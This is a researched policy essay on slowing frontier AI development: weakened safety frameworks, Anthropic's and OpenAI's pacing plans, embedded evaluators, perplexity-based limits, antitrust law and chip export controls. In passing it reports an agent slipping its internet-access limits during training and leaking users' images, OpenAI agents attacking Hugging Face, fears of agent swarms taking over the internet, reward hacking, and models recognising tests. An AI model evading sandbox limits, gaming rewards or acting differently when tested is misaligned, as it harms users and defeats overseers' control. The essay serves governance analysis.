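The easiest remedy is for developers to publish a complete list of changes to their frameworks. California requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, and the EU's code of practice asks for a change log that explains how and why the framework changed. Zhu points out that a company can satisfy both with a few general remarks. Companies didn't fully announce 60% of changes in revisions before California's law took effect and 67% afterwards, though there were too few revisions to draw conclusions about the law. Zhu proposes that developers list every changed commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies for most of its revisions, but did not do so for version 3.0, its largest. A list would show which commitments had weakened but wouldn't stop companies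 from weakening them, and a company could bury the important changes among hundreds of punctuation corrections.

Outside audits test whether a company does what it has promised. Anthropic pays for a yearly review of this kind, but the review covers only procedure, not whether the safeguards work. An auditor who reads only the current framework also judges the company by a standard that includes every earlier weakening. Audits would be more useful if auditors compared versions of the framework, and if someone other than the company chose and paid them.

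A minimum standard in law binds careless companies too, so a careful one doesn't lose customers by meeting it. Current laws do little to set such a standard. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking the developer's own framework. That fine is very small compared with Anthropic's revenue, and a developer can avoid it by promising less in its framework. A real minimum standard would require specific safeguards, such as outside testing before release, regardless of the company's own policy.

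Companies may weaken their own safeguards to match a regulatory minimum. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In 2026 it changed this to every twelve months, saying it was aligning the schedule "with regulatory obligations". The EU's code calls for a review at least once a year.

Another approach is to make promises harder to withdraw. A company might have to give six months' notice before weakening a safeguard, while improvements take effect at once. It could not then drop a filter in the week of a rival's launch, and its staff, customers and regulators would have time to object. An independent body could waive the notice period when a rule turned out to be mistaken. Rivals would get the same warning, though, and might loosen their own safeguards first. A company could also delete a notice period that existed only in its own framework, so the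 requirement would have to be in a law, or in contracts with customers large enough to enforce it.

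## Can rival AI companies agree to slow down together?

A developer that slows down alone may be overtaken by a less careful rival, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause. If all the leading developers slowed down by the same amount, none would fall behind the others. In 2026 several of them began to discuss this openly as "pacing", which would slow the development of the most capable models without stopping it.

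### From a staff statement to two rival plans

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI laboratories signed a statement in favour of pacing. Some supporters wanted to limit an acceleration they expected, rather than make AI advance more slowly than it does now. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces a debate in which one signatory, the policy writer Dean Ball, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Ball thought that most of the signatories he knew agreed. Another participant preferred a speed limit to a pause, but did not know how to impose one or measure the speed.

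On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons: recursive self-improvement had made AI progress drastically faster since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

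When others called for a pause in 2023, Amodei saw no use for the extra time, because the models of that period were too weak to deceive people or to act coherently on their own. Researchers can now study such behaviour directly, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the danger. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators permanent access, much like that of an employee.
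2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. According to the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, and Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. President Trump refused to slow down. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

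Trump did sign a weaker agreement on 29 September. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies also signed, is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

Two more detailed proposals followed on 30 November. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined an American law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing more generally. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each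 limit only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient.

The plans differ mainly over who decides. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains that Amodei wants public agencies or licensed inspectors to have the power to block a model's training or release. OpenAI's plan relies on an agreement among developers, and does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that ignored the limit.

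### Inspectors inside the company

A developer can hardly keep an agreement with its rivals if it can't tell whether they are keeping it too. Embedded evaluators would help it find out by checking whether a company follows its own safety practices, reporting incidents, and examining how the company trains its models as well as the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

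Evaluators could also make penalties more practical. In the earlier game with two developers, a regulator that caught 5% of cases needed a fine above 40 to make care the better choice. If an evaluator caught half of them, a fine above 4 would be enough.

The evaluation organisation METR has already tried something close to this at Anthropic, where it investigated from 12 August to 29 October how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the main result was that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety framework.

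Outsiders can't check how METR reached this result. Anthropic could redact anything confidential, and METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. In a summary that uncutnews.ch republished in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR writes that Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative about the risk. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Anthropic said it removed the details because they could help other developers advance, which is a reasonable concern if pacing is meant to slow those developers down.

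The same concern limits what evaluators may see. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the original commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI but reports that neither company is giving evaluators full employee-like access, because both have trade secrets to protect. One evaluator could partly solve this by working inside several companies and telling each one only whether the others are complying. If the companies all trusted the evaluator, they would not need to see the evidence themselves, but a careless or dishonest evaluator could leak secrets from all of them.

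### A wait before the next generation

Anthropic now makes any newly trained model that advances the frontier wait 14 days before it can help make future models more capable, though it can work on safety and security in the meantime. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at all leading developers, with a qualified agency able to extend it. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would stop each generation of models from immediately speeding up the next.

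A fixed wait slows a fast process proportionally more than a slow one. Suppose a new model needs 90 days to help build a better one. A 14-day wait lengthens that cycle by about 16%, to 104 days. If automation later shortens the 90 days to 10, the same wait more than doubles the cycle, to 24 days. No matter how good the models become, a developer could complete at most 26 cycles a year with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait.

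Anthropic's current rule therefore makes little difference at today's speeds, and would still permit a new generation of models every two weeks. The proposed law would be much stricter. Neither limits how much a single generation can improve on the last, and a developer can keep using its previous model for research while it waits.

The definitions would also matter. A company might release a series of small improvements and argue that none of them advances the frontier. It might classify work on following instructions as alignment research, although customers will pay for a model that follows instructions better. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that Anthropic alone decides which work counts as safety and which as capability. The author compares the rule to written instructions that coding agents sometimes ignore, and would prefer a technical barrier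 that enforces it.

### Perplexity as a speedometer

OpenAI would set its limits mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose a model predicts the next four tokens of a passage with probabilities of ½, ¼, ½ and ¼. Their product is 1/64, and the fourth root of that, about 0.35, is the typical probability the model gave to the correct token. Perplexity is 1 divided by this number, or about 2.8, which means that each prediction is about as uncertain as a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

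Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.04 in this example. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The scores measure how well each model predicts OpenAI's internal code. The percentages below assume natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Abilities that appeared |
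|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity score. Perplexity has stayed informative since the early GPT models, while tests of particular skills become useless once models master them. Pachocki proposes that developers commit not to cross a first limit until they can monitor AI well enough, for instance by finding a successor to reading a model's written reasoning, the current practice.

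Perplexity also has an advantage over a limit on computing power. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which such a limit would not cover. A METR employee, speaking personally, made this point in a discussion collected in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own curve in return, but found perplexity an inadequate basis for a limit. A model first learns to predict text, then learns from rewards to solve problems and carry out tasks, and perplexity measures only the first stage.

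The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports the figures behind this objection in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through, although o3 was much more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, with capability scores of 130, 133 and 140 at almost the same loss. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, and that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies that use different data. Because some text is inherently unpredictable, perplexity also has a minimum, which nobody knows.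 Near that minimum, a tiny improvement in perplexity could correspond to a large gain in ability.

Kaplan also objects that developers could manipulate the measure once something depended on it, for example by leaving the type of text used in the test out of the training data. Kaplan's other objection is that developers might rely more on learning from rewards, which can teach agents to pursue high scores if the rewards are badly designed. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with more first-stage training showed somewhat less misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that models increasingly recognise tests, so part of the decline may not be real.

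According to IT之家, Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including capability tests after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI speeds up research, embedded evaluators, and a waiting period before internal use. This combination would be harder to cheat than a single number, and the figures for o3 and GPT-4.5 are a strong argument against using perplexity alone. But the companies would also have more to disagree about, since they would have to agree on each test and on how to handle conflicting results.

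### Limits on training, and the lead over China

A simpler way to slow AI development would be to limit the computing power used for training. It appeals partly because leading developers might lose less than expected. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in ability requires several times more computing power than the last. If a step takes ten times as much, a company that gives up half its computing power falls behind by only 0.3 of a step.

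The limit on training compute would have to be low, though. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. A cap at 10²⁶, the threshold California's law on safety frameworks uses to define a frontier model, would not have restricted most of those models.

Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, since otherwise Chinese developers would overtake them. ChinaTalk estimates that the lead is six to seven months, but would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't follow closely behind American ones. Following closely lets them learn from the outputs of American models, copy proven methods, and hear ideas that leak out of American laboratories.

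If American companies waited another six months to release each new model, Chinese companies would have older models to learn from, and the American lead might stay the same or widen. A limit on computing power would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it. These estimates weaken the argument that the United States can do nothing without China. But delaying releases doesn't slow what companies build and use internally, which is where recursive self-improvement happens.

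A larger lead over China might not make American officials more willing to slow down. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at GovAI, spoke to people in Washington who wanted to widen the lead before slowing down, and asked how big it had to be. None of them had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that bigger was always better. Qian thinks fear of losing the race leads people to exaggerate scattered evidence of Chinese strength. If Qian is right, setting a numerical target in advance would help more than gaining another few months of lead, because officials could no longer postpone the decision indefinitely.

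### When slowing down is a cartel

Even companies that want to slow down together may not be legally free to agree to it. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade in the United States. Courts normally condemn an agreement between competitors to fix prices or limit output without considering whether it did any good. For other agreements, they weigh the benefits and harms, but count only effects on competition. A promise by the main developers not to train better models for six months could easily look like a limit on output.

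A concern for safety may not excuse an agreement between rivals to slow down. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The Court replied that the law doesn't allow a defence based on the idea that competition itself is harmful. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they said they had to slow down together because competition makes AI less safe.

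Encouragement from officials doesn't make an agreement lawful either. In a 1940 case, oil companies that had jointly bought up surplus gasoline to support its price argued that the government had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that this would give them no immunity without authority from Congress. The White House Accord therefore can't by itself protect developers that agree on limits.

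Antitrust enforcers have good reason to be suspicious of companies that agree to delay a technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring for years to hold back equipment that reduced air pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting the conspiracy. An agreement not to be first had saved each company money at the public's expense, and the members of an AI agreement could profit similarly. If no company releases a better model, they can all sell their existing ones for longer and with less pressure to cut prices.

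Plenty of cooperation is already lawful. A company can pause on its own, even to copy a rival's pause, as long as the two haven't agreed to it. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law, which suggests that developers can warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their agents. Developers can usually create common tests, and they can jointly ask Congress to impose a limit on all developers.

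A public offer to slow down if others do is legally riskier. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, because its chief executive had used an investor call to invite a competitor to end a price war, even though no agreement followed. An offer to delay a dangerous model has a much better purpose, but a cautious company lawyer might still advise against it.

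Companies that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan. Its answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs, who can sue for three times their losses. Congress could remove the risk altogether. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed an antitrust exemption for cooperation on AI safety, but developers can't rely on it unless it becomes law. The Defense Production Act is a precedent, since it gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under voluntary agreements organised by the government. Officials used it in 2020 to let manufacturers and distributors coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic.

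Amodei's solution doesn't require an agreement, because a law would bind each company separately. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, criticizes this approach, arguing that rules aimed at developers with large legal teams would let those developers write the rules and shut others out. In remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker, Le Pogam adds that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it.

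Whether a rule protects the leading companies depends on what it restricts. Requiring every developer to buy an expensive licence would keep newcomers out. A delay only on models more capable than any before them would hold back the leaders and give smaller companies time to catch up. An antitrust exemption could further reduce the risk of protecting the leaders if it let any developer join, banned discussion of prices and customers, and expired unless Congress renewed it.

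### What the companies did in the meantime

Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were moving. The company also began training sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal, and says it fixed over 18,000 security problems. Smaller research projects went ahead, which will make up for some of the lost time. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

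OpenAI had already paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work. Its leaders say this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but they give no exact date or duration. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* notes that it was unclear in early December whether the pause had ended. The pause followed a series of incidents. In one, an agent got around limits on its internet access during a training task and reached a public chatbot service, and users' images leaked. Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. OpenAI's pause is weaker evidence that companies are willing to slow down for others' sake, because OpenAI had urgent problems of its own to fix.

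Neither company stopped selling new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. It later suspended general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google employee, had reported "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in September.

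Google's releases are consistent with the fear that other companies will go ahead while one waits, but they don't show that Google took advantage of the pauses, because it must have been preparing these models before either one began. Google also didn't break an agreement, since Hassabis had only expressed support for the idea. By early December, no two developers had committed to the same limit.

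### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its training run, and outsiders won't necessarily know when the run starts. Tech Trenches makes this objection but still believes the company moved something. The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, filed on 26 October, already mentioned a delay of more than a month to protect models from theft. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to legal trouble, so the delay is more likely to be real. The filing doesn't establish how long training would have taken otherwise, or whether the company would have been ready in November.

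OpenAI's pause is harder to check because its dates are unknown. Outsiders also can't recalculate the company's perplexity figures, because they come from its internal code. Embedded evaluators could confirm both companies' statements if they had access to planning documents and records of computer use. They would have to be there before a pause began, since afterwards they could only compare the company's account with the records it had kept.

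Share prices are a tempting substitute because investors have money at stake. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% at $98.85 in early trading on 30 November. They had fallen below their original price of $83 the week before. Tech Trenches concludes that investors did not regard six weeks as a cost.

The price rise can't support that conclusion. The delay had been public for more than a month, so the share price should already have reflected most of its cost. The new information on 30 November included the proposed law, which might help Anthropic if it restricted rivals more than Anthropic. The index company MSCI was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which obliged many funds to buy the shares regardless of their views on pacing.

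A cleaner test would look for an unexpected delay that didn't coincide with other news, and compare the company's share price with those of its rivals. Even this would show only how investors expected the delay to affect profits. Shares might rise because a pause made the company safer or because an agreement had reduced competition, and they might fall even if the pause protected everyone else.

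### Limits on what rivals could see

The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem of trust during the Cold War. They often dealt with it by limiting the activities they could observe from outside, rather than those that worried them most. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from fallout and pressure waves. It permitted underground tests because the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow for telling small tests from earthquakes. The Americans asked for seven a year, and the Soviets offered two or three.

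The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more nuclear tests after it than before, mostly underground. France and China did not sign and continued testing in the atmosphere for years. A pacing agreement that covered only public releases could have the same weakness, because companies could keep using new models internally.

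The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) led in 1972 to a temporary freeze on American and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles. Each country could use satellites to count the other's missile silos and photograph its submarines under construction, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them. Satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried. The agreement did not limit warheads, and both countries put more of them on each missile.

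A limit on perplexity could fail in much the same way, because it would restrict the first stage of training while developers made their models more capable in the second. The negotiators of the next agreement, SALT II, partly solved the problem by changing how they counted. If a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as having several. Developers could similarly judge a model by the most capable version anybody had made from it. The US Senate never approved SALT II, but both governments largely kept to its limits for several years.

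Later treaties relied less on watching from a distance. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors beside one in Utah, for 13 years. They checked what left the factories without learning everything that went on inside. Evaluators at AI companies need to see more than that, because a dangerous model can cause harm even if it is only used inside the company.

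## What can governments control through chips, licences and other chokepoints?

Missile silos were a good subject for a treaty because satellites could count them and few countries could build them. AI development also depends on a few large, countable things. A government that controls one of these chokepoints can restrict every developer at once, even if the developers don't trust one another. A chokepoint can also be a required step in an activity, such as getting a licence or using a payment network.

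*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms, which people can copy. Its reasons can also be used to test other chokepoints. A chokepoint should have few suppliers and no easy substitute, and an authority should be able to detect and measure its use and deny access to anyone who breaks the rules.

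| Chokepoint | Suppliers and substitutes | Detecting, measuring and denying use | Process it can slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | One maker of the most advanced kind; older machines are a costly substitute | Easy, since the machines are few, huge and need regular servicing | Growth of a rival chip industry |
| Advanced chips | A few designers and factories; slower chips are a partial substitute | Easy before sale, hard afterwards | Training of frontier models |
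| Large data centres | Many owners; several smaller sites can replace one large one | Easy to find and cut off, but hard to tell what they compute | Training, and running agents in very large numbers |
| Cloud accounts | A few big providers and many small ones | Providers meter use and can stop it at once, but customers can hide behind intermediaries | Training by foreign rivals, and copying of models |
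| Licences to train or release | One government per territory; developers may move | Works only if officials know about the project | The race between developers in that territory |
| Identity and payments for AI agents | A few card networks, many banks; cryptocurrency is a substitute | Payments leave records, but an agent can pose as its owner | Handover of business decisions |

Chipmaking machines come closest to passing every test. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. It sells a few dozen a year, and the Dutch government has not let it sell any to China. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has made fairly advanced chips on older machines by printing some layers several times, which costs more and spoils more chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme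 ultraviolet machine, but it had not yet made a working chip.

### What chip controls can't reach

Chip controls mainly affect the training of new frontier models. They do little to stop thousands of companies from handing decisions to existing models, because using a model takes far less computation than training it.

If a government stopped all frontier training, an insurer would still have plenty of computing power to automate its claims department. Suppose the insurer's model uses 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to process each token. That takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, or 2 × 10¹⁵ for a claim of 10,000 tokens. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes as much computation as processing 50 billion such claims.

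It would also have a model to run, because anyone can download an open-weight model, and a copy already on a company's own computers can't be recalled. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

A severe chip shortage or a tax on computing could still slow the handover by making machine decisions more expensive. But Epoch AI also finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a tax that doubled the cost would delay companies by just over three months.

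### How quickly a computing limit goes out of date

That 13-fold figure is for the price of using a model. How well a limit on training works depends on how quickly developers reduce the computation needed to train an equally capable model. If that computation falls by a factor of r each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁶/rᵗ after t years. With a threefold annual fall, it will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years, so a fixed limit of 10²⁶ will no longer cover it.

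The best-documented estimate is slightly lower than threefold. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. At that rate, the same model would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations after two years. The paper's range for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

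Progress may have sped up since then. METR's study at Anthropic found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, though it didn't measure this kind of efficiency separately. If the halving time has fallen to four months, the two-year figure is only 1.6 × 10²⁴. However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) traced most of the historical gains to methods that help large models more than small ones. Small developers may therefore be catching up more slowly than the average suggests.

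Governments can keep lowering the compute limit as training becomes more efficient. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can adjust that number accordingly, and can also designate models below it.

But lowering the limit makes it harder to enforce. An H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022, does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. If it costs $2 an hour to rent, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. If the computation needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year, an equally able model would cost about $570,000 to train after five years, even if chips got no cheaper. Officials can track a dozen companies that spend $140 million on a training run, but they can hardly track everyone who can spend half a million. A computing limit can therefore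 delay the spread of a particular ability by some years. It remains more useful for controlling the most advanced models, as long as the leading developers still need far more computation than anyone else.

### What American chip controls have achieved

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia, the leading designer, responded with the A800 and then the H800, which were just slow enough to comply with the rules. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Officials banned both chips in 2023, and Nvidia designed the slower H20. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again a few months later.

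In December 2025 it agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Tencent and Alibaba, both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, accounted for 225,000 of them. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China.

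Despite the reversals, Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top US laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. On past trends, that would give the US laboratories a lead of about 13 months, but the institute thinks Chinese developers recover half of it by distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones.

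Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. This gap is consistent with export controls slowing Chinese developers, but it doesn't show how much the controls contributed. American companies might have led anyway, because they had more money and an earlier start, and there is no comparable record from before the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave more direct evidence in 2024, when he said the company's problem was the chip ban, not money. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, has reportedly postponed releases because it lost access to chips.

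Recent measurements of the gap between US and Chinese AI seem to conflict. In an October analysis, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% and questioned the value of the controls, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on an index of many tests, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article suggests the gap could grow to nine months.

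The first comparison was between scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single set of tests, and it predates Fable 5.2. A 3% difference on a test that several models have nearly mastered is also a poor guide to how long catching up would take. Overall, the evidence suggests that chip controls have delayed Chinese developers by months but have not stopped them from building advanced models.

### Smugglers, tenants and copyists

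Smuggling chips is one way around the controls. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The wide range shows how little officials know about chips after they are sold. Investigators recently found Nvidia's B300, a newer restricted chip, in a data centre used by China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

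Renting was simpler because Chinese companies could use restricted chips in other countries without importing them. A Commerce Department rule now requires a licence for data centres that give companies based in China more than a certain amount of computing power. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It can apply to chips that a foreign data centre had already installed if the centre changes how it uses them.

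The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed above, these chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but only about 14 months to complete one of 1.1 × 10²⁵. This limit will therefore also become less effective as training improves.

The rule may not survive a legal challenge. The Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing power wasn't an export, because nothing was shipped to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had also urged Congress to pass a law giving it authority over such rentals, apparently because it thought a new law was necessary.

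Distillation requires only accounts with an American developer, not restricted chips. ChinaTalk reports that one campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. It expects attackers to find ways around them, and a grey market already resells access to its models through foreign intermediaries. Developers can close an account much faster than customs officers can find a chip, but a banned customer can open another account.

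### Who controls the controllers?

The small number of suppliers makes chips easier to supervise, but it also gives one very rich company, Nvidia, a strong interest in how officials supervise them. Lau and colleagues, for example, recount a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department, and the Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the commerce secretary's family influenced his decisions. A department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure.

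None of this proves that Nvidia captured its regulator, but it is a good reason not to leave the decisions to one department. Publishing licensing records also helps. The public learned of the 880,000 approvals only because the chairman of a House committee released the records.

Congress may soon take away some of the discretion. One bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The Chip Security Act would help officials trace exported chips, and the MATCH Act would restrict chip-making machines. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that all three have cleared the last obstacle to joining the annual defence bill, though they won't become law unless that bill passes.

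Tighter controls also give Chinese companies more reason to replace American chips. DeepSeek is already adapting its software to Huawei's chips. This could eventually weaken the chokepoint, though Huawei's suppliers still need machines they can't buy from ASML. Restrictions on those machines may therefore last longer than restrictions on chips. Even with these restrictions, ASML expects to make about 20% of its 2026 revenue in China.

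### Counting plutonium and counting chips

Nuclear safeguards are the main precedent for controlling a dangerous technology through a scarce material. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes a large industrial plant. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons declare their material to the International Atomic Energy Agency and let its inspectors check it.

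The agency counts 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. If a plant starts with 100 kg, receives 20 and ships 30, inspectors should find 90. If they find only 89, the missing kilogram could be a measurement error or a theft. In a plant that processes 8,000 kg a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, so inspectors also rely on seals and cameras.

Chips are easier to count, because they come in whole units with serial numbers, but inspectors need to know what the chips have been computing. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally record the state of the model they are training. Developers would keep enough information for inspectors to check that the records match the training they declared. Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. If 1% of a large number of chips took part in a forbidden training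 run, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

This works only for chips that inspectors know about, and nuclear inspectors had the same difficulty. They regularly visited Iraq's declared sites while the government ran a secret weapons programme, and they discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then sought wider rights of access, which many countries have since accepted. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Even so, nuclear weapons have spread less than President Kennedy feared. He said in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and nine have them now. Military alliances, as well as inspections, helped keep the number down.

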